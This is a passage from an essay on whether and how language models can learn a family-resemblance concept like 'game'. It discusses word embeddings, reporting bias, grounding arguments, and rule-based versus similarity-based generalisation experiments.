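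Unlike the features that Rosch and Mervis collected, these contexts are facts about wording. Having a winner is an attribute of chess, whereas "play" is just the verb that English speakers use with it. They use it with all three games here, and also with violins, tricks and Hamlet. A model could therefore follow a hidden and rather shallow rule, such as "a game is whatever people play, apart from instruments, tricks and parts", and pass many tests that use familiar games.

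### From counting to prediction

Language models don't build a table of counts and then take logarithms. The link between counting and prediction is clearest in skip-gram with negative sampling, a method for training word embeddings that became popular through the word2vec software. It gives every word a list of numbers **w**, and every context another list **c**. In practice the contexts are single words within a few places of the target, not phrases like those in the table. For each real pair in the text, the method also draws k random contexts for the same word. Training adjusts the numbers so that the model can tell real pairs from random ones, using the formula

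P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−**w**·**c**))

where **w**·**c** is the sum of the products of the two lists' entries. Levy and Goldberg proved that, if the lists are long enough, the best possible values satisfy

**w**·**c** = PMI(w, c) − log k

We can check this with chess and "play ___", treated as a single context. The text contains 32 real pairs of the two. With k = 5, the 100 occurrences of chess produce 500 random draws, and about 2% of these, or 10, will be "play ___". The most accurate odds the model can give that such a pair is real are therefore 32 to 10. By the formula for P(real), **w**·**c** is the natural logarithm of those odds, which is 1.16. The PMI is log 16, or 2.77, and subtracting log 5, or 1.61, gives the same result.

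The method implicitly factorises a shifted PMI matrix, a table with a row for every word, a column for every context and a shifted PMI value in every cell. Without building this table, training finds two much narrower ones, one of word embeddings and one of context embeddings, whose product approximates it. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so their full table would have about 36 billion cells, while each of their embeddings had between 100 and 1,000 numbers. Because the embeddings are so small, the match is only approximate. Levy and Goldberg's trained skip-gram models deviated from the best possible value of the training objective by between 6% and 39%, depending on the settings.

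The limited space probably helps categories form. Words with similar rows can share most of their numbers with little loss of accuracy, so a compact solution will tend to place them close together. Levy and Goldberg call it intuitive that words in similar contexts should get similar embeddings, but they know of no formal proof that the method guarantees it.

Words can appear in similar contexts without belonging to the same category. "Racket" and "umpire" appear in much the same contexts as "tennis", but neither is a game. Huebner and Willits (2018), in *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, compared skip-gram with two recurrent networks, an older kind of language model that reads text in order. They trained all three on about five million words of speech to American children under four. Skip-gram did about as well as the better recurrent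 network overall, but it grouped words more by theme and less by kind. Skip-gram doesn't learn exact word order, which might help to separate kind from theme, because "chess" fits into the same slot in a sentence as "tennis" but "umpire" usually doesn't.

Predicting the next word, as chatbots do, seems to have a similar effect. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) analysed an idealised model and found that its embeddings reflect a table of which words ever follow which contexts. Their example used sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is ...", completed with plant and animal names. The strongest pattern in the table separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. In *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), a model learned an artificial language of 48 symbols only by predicting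 the next symbol. The distances between its embeddings closely matched how much the symbols' contexts differed, though the training data never grouped the symbols.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of which. In real text, words close together in WordNet occur near each other more often. From this alone, Nava and Wyart predicted how embeddings should separate broad categories and then narrower ones. The prediction held for word2vec embeddings and, to a good approximation, for Gemma 2B, a transformer from Google. This is the best evidence in this section that the skip-gram result carries over to modern models. However, their mathematics doesn't cover how transformers train, and they left out ambiguous words.

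### Embeddings that change with context

The similarity between "patience" and "chess" is only 0.64 because "patience" is ambiguous. It can mean the card game or the virtue that people run out of, and a method that gives each word a single embedding has to mix the two meanings. Without the last column of the table, the similarity would be 0.94.

A transformer also starts with one embedding for each token, but its layers then revise that embedding using the surrounding text. The word "patience" gets different numbers after "she laid out the cards for a game of" than after "he was running out of". Huebner and Willits observed the same thing in a recurrent network, whose internal patterns for "june" fell into distinct clusters because the word was sometimes a name and sometimes a month. In a model that reads from left to right, only earlier words can affect the numbers for a given word. If a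 sentence begins with "Patience", the model can't use the clue "is a card game" until it reaches those words.

A transformer can treat "game" differently in a sentence about small children than in one about a casino, which a single embedding for the word can't do. It can also use the order and meaning of a whole sentence. A count of which words occur together would add one for "war" and "for fun" after the sentence "nobody goes to war for fun", ignoring the negation, whereas a transformer can in principle take "nobody" into account.

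### What writers leave out

Text is a skewed sample of what people know. Writers seldom mention what their readers take for granted, and they dwell on what is unusual. Researchers call this reporting bias. A match report gives the score and the controversial penalty, but it doesn't explain that the players accepted the rules for the sake of playing. If Suits is right, that attitude separates a game from a lawsuit, but writers rarely mention it.

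Most studies of reporting bias have used colours, because writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) concluded that the bias inherently limits models trained only on text. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found it in every model tested, and larger models did no better. But *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) tested the much larger GPT-3 and PaLM and concluded that very large models can overcome some of it. These findings are compatible if the improvement appears only at a large scale, and today's models are well past GPT-3's scale. The bias also affects people. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites evidence that blind people's beliefs about animal colours reflect the poor colour information in what sighted people say.

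Text also contains few negative examples. The exemplar model needed stored non-games to exclude war, but people rarely write "ploughing is not a game". The random pairs in skip-gram don't fill this gap, because the model learns from them only that a pairing is accidental, not that a thing falls outside a category.

Still, if "war" and "play" are both common but rarely occur together, that is evidence that war is not a game. Regular use of a different verb is better evidence, and in English, people *wage* war. Researchers have studied the same question in grammar, where children learn not to say "she laughed the baby" though hardly anyone tells them not to. In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026), models trained on speech to children learned to avoid such errors partly from examples of the alternative, "she made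 the baby laugh". A substantial part of the evidence came from sentences with other verbs of the same type. A model might likewise learn that war is not a game partly from how people write about sieges and invasions, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Definitions in the training text

None of the calculations above uses a definition, but a real model could rely on definitions in its training text, which come from dictionaries, rulebooks and quite possibly Suits. (The text may also include people's published typicality ratings, which would be a separate problem for typicality tests.) Even Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia, whose articles typically open by saying what kind of thing their subject is. *Term Definitions Help Hypernymy Detection* (2018) found that giving a system the definitions of two terms helped it judge whether one was a kind of the other.

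A fair test should remove definitions of "game" from the training text but keep sentences like "chess is a game", which only supply labelled examples. Wittgenstein thought people learn the word from such examples. The general method is to train a model from scratch on text that the experimenter controls and see what it still learns. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) calls this controlled rearing, by analogy with experiments that control what newborn chicks see.

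One option is to train a model on a small body of text with few definitions. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) uses 50 million words from speech to children, telephone conversations, children's stories and subtitles, with no dictionary or encyclopedia. Huebner and Willits used only five million words, and their networks developed category structure. Games were the smallest of the 29 categories they examined, with six words. Parents do explain words to children, so this kind of text still contains some definitions.

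Small corpora also make failures hard to interpret. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on what individual children heard improved less on tests of meaning when given more data, and in one set of experiments their knowledge of the world barely improved. If such a model couldn't tell games from non-games, the cause might be a lack of definitions or just too little text. *LittleLearner* (Li and Wiedemer, 2026) offers a compromise with a corpus of 88 billion tokens built around the American school curriculum. This makes it easier to establish what a model has and hasn't been trained on, but school material is likely to contain plenty of definitions.

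The other option is to filter a large corpus. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes filtered corpus training, in which researchers remove every sentence of a certain kind, train a new model on the rest, and compare it with one trained on everything. Researchers have mostly used this method to study grammar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) removed sentences that directly demonstrated particular constructions, in one case only 0.22% of the corpus. The researchers deliberately made the filters too broad, then checked a sample by hand for sentences the filters had missed.

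Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that embeddings still capture the relation between "king" and "queen", which parallels the one between "man" and "woman", after all the word pairs that exemplify it are removed from the training text, because other words carry enough of the pattern. But those pairs are not definitions, and no published study seems to have removed the definitions of a concept like "game" and trained a model on the remaining text.

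Researchers could probably test whether a model needs definitions to learn what counts as a game. They could train one model on text without dictionary entries, philosophical discussions and sentences of the form "a game is an activity that ...", and a second model on text with an equal amount of other writing about games removed. If both models sorted and graded games equally well, the definitions would not have been necessary. The hard part would be catching paraphrases, including definitions of related words such as "sport". Influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training text contributed to a particular output, might help. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies them to grammar.

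Invented words almost entirely avoid the problem of leaks. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) made up eight entities and arranged them in a hidden tree of categories, where entities in the same category shared made-up properties. They mixed sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely" into the ordinary training text of existing models. These sentences only paired entities with properties, without naming a category or indicating which entities belonged together. After a model learned a new property of one entity, it assigned that property a higher probability for the entity's nearest relative than it did properties learned from more distant entities. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties.

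So a model can form a category from scattered facts and use it to draw new conclusions, even when the text contains no definition. The effect was weaker in bigger models trained on the same amount of data, perhaps because they could more easily memorise each fact separately. However, every category in the tree had properties that all its members shared and nothing outside it had, so a model could have discovered a definition for each one. Sobotka and colleagues expect messier categories to weaken the effect without reversing it, but they have not tested that. A closer analogue of "game" would be a category of invented entities with overlapping properties but none common to them all.

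## Arguments that text alone cannot teach such a concept

A model that sorts invented words into categories has plainly learned something from text, but there are three well-known arguments that text could not teach it a word like "game". Some imply that the model will sooner or later misuse the word, which a test of its answers could reveal. The others are compatible with the model using the word exactly as people might. Their conclusion is only that it would not understand the word or follow the norms for it, and no test of its answers could settle whether that is true.

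### Correct answers and following a rule

In §185 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write a series of numbers by adding 2. All goes well up to 1000, but then the pupil writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and thinks he is going on as before. His earlier work can't settle whether he is right, because it fits his way of continuing as well as his teacher's. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, give a shorter example. The series 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number is double the last, and with 10 if the rule is to add 2 and 4 in turn. It can even continue with 7004, because the formula

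f(n) = 1165n³ − 6989n² + 12814n − 6988

gives 2, 4 and 8 for its first three values and 7004 for its fourth.

The teacher could explain the rule in other words, but the pupil could misread those too. In §201, Wittgenstein points out that if following a rule were only a matter of interpreting it, any answer would fit the rule under some interpretation. On a common reading, he thinks one continuation is correct because people share a practice of continuing that way, in which they learn from examples, correct one another and largely agree.

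Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit both addition and "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant "plus" and not "quus". Her disposition to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57 doesn't settle the question, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, so being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it the correct one.

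A language model's weights likewise determine what it will say about a newly invented pastime, but they don't make that answer right. Even tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, an internal structure that causes the model's verdicts, wouldn't answer Kripke's question. The difficulty is especially clear for family-resemblance concepts. A teacher who says "add 2" can at least point to a formula, but if she says "this and similar things are called games", the correct use of the word depends on which similarities count, and no list of examples settles that.

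Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this line of thought to language models. With "game" as the example, the argument runs as follows:

1. Using a word correctly means following a norm, and a norm exists only in a practice where people correct one another and answer for what they say.
2. A language model produces words but has no place in such a practice.
3. Therefore a model doesn't follow the norm for "game", however closely its answers match people's.

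Fenoglio gives three differences between a model and the person who talks to it. Only the person judges whether an answer is correct, only people bear the consequences of acting on it, and an answer counts in a conversation only once a person takes it up, even if only to reject it. If a model's answer is that chess is not a game, the answer is wrong, but Fenoglio would not call this the model's mistake, because the model never committed itself to anything. He thinks these differences would remain even if models became more capable.

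One reply is that people often correct language models. Learning to predict text corrects a model only towards what the writer wrote next, whether or not it was true. But developers usually then train a chatbot on answers that people have written or rated. If a model calls a lawsuit a game and raters mark the answer down, further training makes such answers less likely, much as a parent's correction does with a child. Users also object to answers, and a model will often change its verdict for the rest of the conversation, although its weights normally stay the same.

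*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) notes that speakers are held to a rule by an ongoing practice, whereas a model is tested against a benchmark, which is a record of people's judgements about a fixed set of cases. The difference matters for "game" because people still extend the word. If they start calling a new pastime a game next year, a model that finished training this year will have had no part in the change. But neither will someone who spends that year in Antarctica, and we would not say that she had lost the concept.

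The same paper notes that a practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't show what capacity produces them. This supports the reply, because a community can decide what counts as a game while individuals, and perhaps models, become good at recognizing games without helping to decide.

Fenoglio says that to make a commitment is to occupy a position in which others can challenge and sanction you, and in which you bear the consequences if they do. He would therefore not accept that correction in training is enough. He says that no behaviour could meet this criterion, but leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

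This means no experiment could refute his argument, but it also limits what the argument can show. Kripke's problem arises for people as well as models, since no fact about a person considered alone makes her answers correct either. So on this view a model lacks a place in a community, but it might still sort and grade games, and extend the word to new cases, as well as any speaker. The argument is compatible with competent use, and its conclusion is only that the model doesn't follow a norm. The reply about feedback is also limited, because it doesn't apply to a model that has only ever predicted text.

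### Words without the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue for a conclusion that behaviour can test. They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning, for them, is a relation between forms and what people use them to get across, which they call communicative intents. In their notation, it is a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i an intent that it can serve to convey. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. The argument is then short:

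1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives only the expressions.
3. A learner cannot work out a relation from one side of it.
4. Therefore such a model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies well, though it has never seen any of the things the messages are about. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can manage small talk, and when A describes a catapult she has made from coconuts, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" A finds this reply sensible only because she assumes that somebody meant it. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from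 some sticks, the octopus cannot give her a useful answer.

Bender and Koller therefore predict that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In late 2019 they asked the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots routinely give sensible answers to such questions, but this doesn't refute the argument, because Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than form. These include systems trained on images, on records of how well conversations went, or on tests where people have labelled how one piece of text relates to another. A chatbot trained on people's ratings, and often on pictures too, arguably falls outside the argument.

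Bender and Koller make the same concession in another thought experiment, about a model that sees all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. They say this model could not learn what the programs do, but admit that the code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input, and that a learner equipped to recognise these could get partial access to meaning. Ordinary text contains similar material, such as rulebooks that state what a player may do in a certain position and match reports that describe what players did. If unit tests count as partial grounding, these seem to count too.

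Someone who accepts Wittgenstein's view that a word's meaning is largely its use might reject the first premise. Text contains many examples of use, so a model that captures its patterns may have captured much of the meaning. Bender and Koller answer that "use" here means what people do with language among other people in the world, not how words are distributed in a collection of text. They have a point about "game", since the text of "Fancy a game?" omits both the chessboard under the speaker's arm and the game the two people then sit down to play.

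In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt discusses the best-known defence of learning from text, by the computer scientist Christopher Manning. Manning's example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one knows something of what the word means and would know more after hearing it played. Someone who has only been told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe also knows something, because they now connect the word with India, reeds and music. Manning concludes that meaning comes in degrees and that networks of connections between words supply some of it.

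Durt objects that the description works only for people who already understand "oboe" and "India". Someone who knew only how Chinese characters combine could study a Chinese book forever without learning what it was about. If every word gets its meaning from other words, words may never connect to anything outside language. But Durt grants that the patterns in text come from people using language in real situations, and thinks these patterns can make up remarkably well for the absence of those situations. Experiments are needed to determine how well they do so.

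### What models recover about the senses and the body

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely models' ratings of words match people's. The human ratings come from two existing collections, which share 4,442 words. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words, and the study uses seven of the scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses and through actions with each of five parts of the body.

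The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each rated the words four times, following the same instructions as the human participants with one change. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how much it experienced something, it kept answering that it had no body, so they asked how much human beings experience it instead.

On most of the seven general scales, the models' average ratings followed people's closely. For pleasantness, the Spearman correlation was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. Correlations were generally lower for the senses and the body, but they are hard to compare across scales because people agree more on some scales than on others. GPT-4's correlation was 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm, for example, and 0.64 for how exciting a thing is.

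Xu and colleagues therefore also tested, for each scale, whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no good evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 (text only) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
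| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The comparisons between people used far fewer pairs for the senses (105) and actions (196) than for the general scales (22,730). Real differences are harder to detect in smaller samples, so if anything the test was more lenient on the scales where the models did worst.

GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. This relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales, but only 26% for Gemini and PaLM 2. The pattern suggests that training on images helped, but the models in each pair also differ in many other ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better or larger-scale training on text may therefore explain a good part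 of the improvement.

The study goes against the strongest version of the grounding argument, since even the text-only models recovered a lot about how people think of things. It supports a weaker claim, that text is a poor guide to bodily experience. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap on actions. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, which would be another case of reporting bias, or their knowledge of actions may depend on having a body. More or better text could help only if the first reason is right. The ratings come from 2023 models, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date.

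Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They asked each model what properties, situations or associations came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four types (physical experience, feelings, social content and associations with other words) and checked whether each word drew the same mix of types from models as from people. They measured the match with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relation and 0 for no linear relation. The best model reached 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. In a second experiment, with different words and types, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few feelings, and larger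 models did no better.

The results were very different when Chlapanis and colleagues named the dimensions and asked for ratings. On 751 nouns and 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion and movement, the best model's agreement with people reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people, and here larger models did better. So the models have much of the information but don't use it as people do when answering freely. This may partly reflect a tendency to answer like a reference book, which chatbots could have picked up in later training. The difference matters because Rosch and Mervis measured family resemblance from lists that people wrote freely. Lists from a model might have shown a different pattern of overlap.

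How much this affects "game" depends on which features matter to the concept. Whether a lawsuit is a game depends on its rules, its aims and why people take part, all of which writers discuss. The similarity between tennis and playing catch depends more on how the body moves. A model that represents movement poorly could therefore identify games correctly and still misjudge some of the similarities between them. Neither study tested this directly.

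### Knowledge held in the body and in a society

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes between kinds of knowledge that people can't put into words, which bears on what learning the concept "game" requires. He calls one kind somatic because people have it in their bodies. For example, a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how. Collins doesn't find this mysterious, since engineers can describe how a bicycle stays upright and build a machine that rides one, even if their description doesn't help a child learn to ride.

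Cycling in traffic also requires knowing what a driver's glance means and when it is acceptable to squeeze past a queue of cars. This varies from one city to another and changes over time. Collins calls it collective tacit knowledge because it belongs to a society and people acquire it by living in that society. He regards it as the real obstacle for machines.

Someone could use the distinction to argue as follows:

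1. Using "game" well requires collective tacit knowledge.
2. People acquire this knowledge only by taking part in the life of a society.
3. A language model reads what a society has written but takes no part in its life.
4. Therefore a language model cannot use "game" well.

The first premise is plausible. "Game" seems to need little somatic knowledge, since a person who has never been able to move her arms can know that tennis is a game. Collins himself cited Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and had never used her hands, but she spoke fluently about the world, largely because other people had read to her.

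Using the word "game" correctly requires a good deal of social knowledge. In Wittgenstein's example, someone asks another person to show the children a game. The speaker doesn't have to add "but not gambling with dice", because anyone who belongs to the society knows that gambling is excluded. A competent speaker also knows that "this isn't a game" is usually a rebuke, and that calling somebody's religious ceremony a game would be an insult.

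The second premise is weaker, and some of Collins's own work counts against it. He argues that people can become fluent in the language of a field without practising it, by talking at length with those who do. He calls this interactional expertise. After spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves, he answered a set of technical questions about their field in 2006. Other specialists compared his answers with a physicist's and could not reliably tell which were his. A model might similarly learn to talk about games without playing them.

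But Collins learned from conversation with people who could correct his mistakes, whereas a model mostly learns from finished text. How much this matters probably depends on how much of the relevant knowledge people write down. People have written a lot about which games suit children, but very little about which games a particular family would find tactless at a funeral. Some concepts tied to a group's identity may be hard to convey in words even between people.

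Unlike Fenoglio's argument, this one implies that models cannot use the concept competently, so it leads to a prediction about their performance. They should do well on familiar games in societies that write a great deal, and worse where usage is local, recent or unwritten. A test of this must keep readers from supplying the meaning or correcting the errors themselves. In the octopus story, A supplies the meaning of "Cool idea, great job!" herself. Fenoglio similarly remarks that an experienced programmer gets good code from the same model that gives a novice code that only looks right, because the experienced programmer's tacit knowledge catches the errors. A safer test would describe a situation, ask the model to choose one game from a fixed list, and compare its choice with those of people who know the situation at first hand.

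## Training experiments: generalising by rule or by similarity

Experimenters who invent a category control what a model learns about it, so they can leave one kind of item out of training and then test how the model classifies items of that kind.

### The held-out combination

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapts a design from experiments on people. For example, a learner might see three coloured shapes with made-up labels and then have to label the missing combination, a blue triangle.

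| | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | hib | hib |
| Blue | fep | ? |

Colour alone accounts for all three labels, so a learner that uses the simplest rule will call the blue triangle a fep. A learner that compares the triangle with the examples has no clear answer, because the triangle has the shape of one hib and the colour of the fep. Dasgupta and colleagues expect such a learner to choose each label about half the time. With c = 1 and equal attention to both features, the exemplar model described earlier gives "fep" a probability of 0.42, slightly under half because the red square counts a little towards "hib".

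Here, a judgement is "rule-based" if it depends on as few features as possible, whether or not the learner has stored a statement of the rule.

In the first of two control conditions, the red triangle is missing from the examples. Both kinds of learner should then answer "fep", since colour is the only feature the blue triangle shares with any example. Adding the red triangle gives a rule-based learner no reason to change its answer, but it pulls a similarity-based learner towards "hib". The resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the learner relies on similarity. In the second control, the red square is missing instead, so colour and shape predict the labels equally well and the answer shows which feature the learner already favours. Without this control, a learner that finds colour easier to pick up might seem to have worked out the colour rule.

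Dasgupta and colleagues tried the design on a small recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". When no training review contained it, the network classified 84% of the held-out reviews correctly. When "film" appeared in training, but only in reviews with the opposite label, accuracy fell to 30.1%, well below 50%, probably because "film" was easier to learn than sentiment. When both features predicted the label, the network classified by sentiment only 19.7% of the time.

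The design separates rules from remembered examples but not from prototypes. The average hib is red and halfway between a square and a triangle, and the average fep is a blue square. If both features count equally, the blue triangle is 1.5 away from the average hib and only 1 away from the average fep, so a prototype learner will also answer "fep". Dasgupta and colleagues also found that a simple model that adds weighted features counted as fully rule-based on their measure. A rule-based result is therefore evidence against the exemplar account, but it doesn't show that the learner has a hidden definition.

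### Learning from training and from the prompt

A transformer can use both information stored in its weights during training and examples in its prompt. Learning from examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, is called in-context learning. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the held-out test on both kinds of information in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

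The first experiments used small transformers trained from scratch. Each object was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each of two features, generated so that neither feature was easier to learn. The transformer received twelve labelled objects and had to label a thirteenth.

To test generalisation from information stored in the weights, Chan and colleagues kept each kind of object's label fixed throughout training and made the twelve objects in the prompt uninformative. In all ten training runs, the transformer classified the held-out combination entirely by the one predictive feature. To test generalisation from the prompt, they reassigned the labels in every training sequence, so the transformer could answer only from the examples in the prompt. Either rules or similarity would have worked in this training. When the three informative combinations then appeared in the prompt, the transformer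 split its answers evenly between their two labels, as a similarity-based learner should. The prompts also included a third label, which the transformer would sometimes have chosen if it had been guessing at random.

Chan and colleagues then gave the coloured shapes to a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The prompts were statements such as "a red triangle is hib", each repeated six times in shuffled order. In the control condition, the model used colour more often than shape. Compared with this, it used colour more when only colour fitted all the examples, and shape more when only shape did, so its use of the prompt was partly rule-based. A 7-billion-parameter model was less rule-based, and a 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost exactly like a similarity-based learner.

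Making the small transformers bigger didn't lead them to apply rules to new examples in the prompt, but training them on sequences in which the correct answer always followed the rule did. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains a lot of rule-like structure, which only large models pick up. Their experiment shows that suitable training data can teach a model to generalise by rule, but not that the 70-billion-parameter model learned to do so this way.

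A model learns "game" mainly in training, so the result about weights matters more here. But Chan and colleagues obtained it only with small transformers and lists of numbers, because testing it in a language model would have meant controlling the training text and retraining on a large scale. It also doesn't hold for every task. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), transformers trained on addition relied on similar sums they had seen and failed on numbers longer than those in training. A rule that uses one of two features is much easier to find than the procedure for addition, so the small transformers may have favoured rules partly because the rule was so simple.

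### Why examples in a prompt act like remembered examples

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, offer a mechanism that could explain similarity-based answers. They trained a one-layer transformer to label an item when the prompt contained a labelled copy of it. In a simplified model of this network, the attention mechanism contributes the score

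z = w · Σⱼ aⱼℓⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(β xⱼ·x) / Σₖ exp(β xₖ·x)

Here x is the new item, xⱼ is an example in the prompt, ℓⱼ is that example's label (+1 or −1), and β and w are numbers set by training. The model predicts the new item's label from a weighted average of the examples' labels, giving the most weight to the examples most similar to the new item. If the items have yes-or-no features coded as +1 and −1, the weights aⱼ are exactly the exemplar model's similarities, scaled to add up to 1, with equal attention to every feature and c = 2β. However, Nguyen and Reddy's task rewards finding a match, so a transformer trained on another task might use attention differently.

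A separate part of the network memorised labels in its weights. The two parts learned largely independently, and how quickly each learned determined which one succeeded. The network memorised the labels and never learned to use the prompt when the training data contained far fewer than about 10,000 different items. With far more, it learned to use the prompt, but could lose this ability if training continued long enough.

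Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar competition in two-layer transformers that predicted sequences from randomly generated processes. They traced one circuit for recognising processes seen in training and another for inferring unfamiliar processes from the prompt. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024; a different Chan) further trained a full language model on various collections of prompts and produced comparable behaviour.

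This work strengthens the case that transformers use different mechanisms for the two sources of information. But neither Nguyen and Reddy nor Gibson and colleagues tested held-out combinations of features, so we can't tell from their results whether learning in the weights generally favours rules.

### How people sort family-resemblance items

People also favour single features, even when the items are built to have a family resemblance. For *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* (1987), Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson drew ten cartoon animals that varied in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. Two animals were opposites on all four features, and each of the other eight differed from one of these two in a single feature. This gave two families of five, and neither had a feature that all its members shared.

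University students had to sort the animals into two groups of five in whatever way seemed natural. Sorting by family resemblance would have produced the more cohesive groups. On average, an animal would have had 9.6 feature matches with the rest of its group and 6.4 with the other group, compared with 9.2 and 7.2 if the students sorted by one feature. Medin and colleagues expected family-resemblance sorting to be very common, but every student sorted by a single feature, such as the number of legs.

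In several more experiments, Medin and colleagues tried animals with six features, animals with individual details, instructions to use all the features, and descriptions of people's personalities. Students still almost never sorted by family resemblance. They did so fairly often only when they had background knowledge that made relations between the features stand out. They would also sort by features that went together rather than by a single feature, especially if one of those features could plausibly cause another.

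Ahn and Medin (1989), in *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting*, proposed that people first look for a defining feature and form initial groups around it. But *Premise typicality as feature inference decision-making in perceptual categories* describes an experiment by Lassaline and Murphy in which people sorted by family resemblance more often after inferring some features of an item from others.

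Sorting also differs from learning. *Constructing concepts without feedback* notes that researchers usually treat the way people sort as a preference rather than something they have learned. Rosch and Mervis's students had no trouble learning letter-string categories with overlapping features when told which string belonged where. People who sort cartoon animals by their legs also use the word "game" competently, although no single feature seems to pick out games. So a model's preference for simple rules in an artificial task doesn't show that it has a simple rule for "game".

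The cartoon animals suggest a better version of the held-out test. The family sort and a sort by head shape place only two animals differently. An experimenter could hold those two back and train a model on the other eight, with the families as labels. Suppose the animals at the centre of the two families are:

- Family A: round head, eight legs, spots and a long tail
- Family B: angular head, four legs, stripes and a short tail

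Head shape is the only feature that perfectly predicts family in the eight training animals. One held-out animal has a round head, but four legs, stripes and a short tail. The head-shape rule puts it in family A, but similarity favours family B, whether the learner uses prototypes (the animal is 1.75 from the average B and 2.25 from the average A) or remembered examples (the exemplar model gives B a probability of 0.63). This version would distinguish a one-feature rule from both similarity accounts, which the test with coloured shapes cannot do.

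The psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins devised another standard set of tasks. It uses eight objects that vary in three yes-or-no features and divides them into two groups of four in six different ways. Type 1 depends on one feature. Type 2 depends on a combination of two, so one group might contain the large squares and the small triangles. Types 3 to 5 can be described as a one-feature rule with exceptions, and Type 6 can only be memorised.

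Type 4 also has a family-resemblance structure. If one group contains every object with at least two of the features "large", "square" and "solid outline", any two members share at least one feature, but no feature is shared by all of them. A model that learned Type 4 might have used overall similarity, counted features, or memorised a rule and its exceptions, so success alone wouldn't show which it had done.

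*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) uses the six types but involves a language model only indirectly. Anthropic's language model Claude 2 generated category-learning tasks, and the researchers trained a separate model on them to predict how people learn. The results are evidence about human learning, but they don't show how Claude itself would learn the six types.

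### Invented categories in ordinary text

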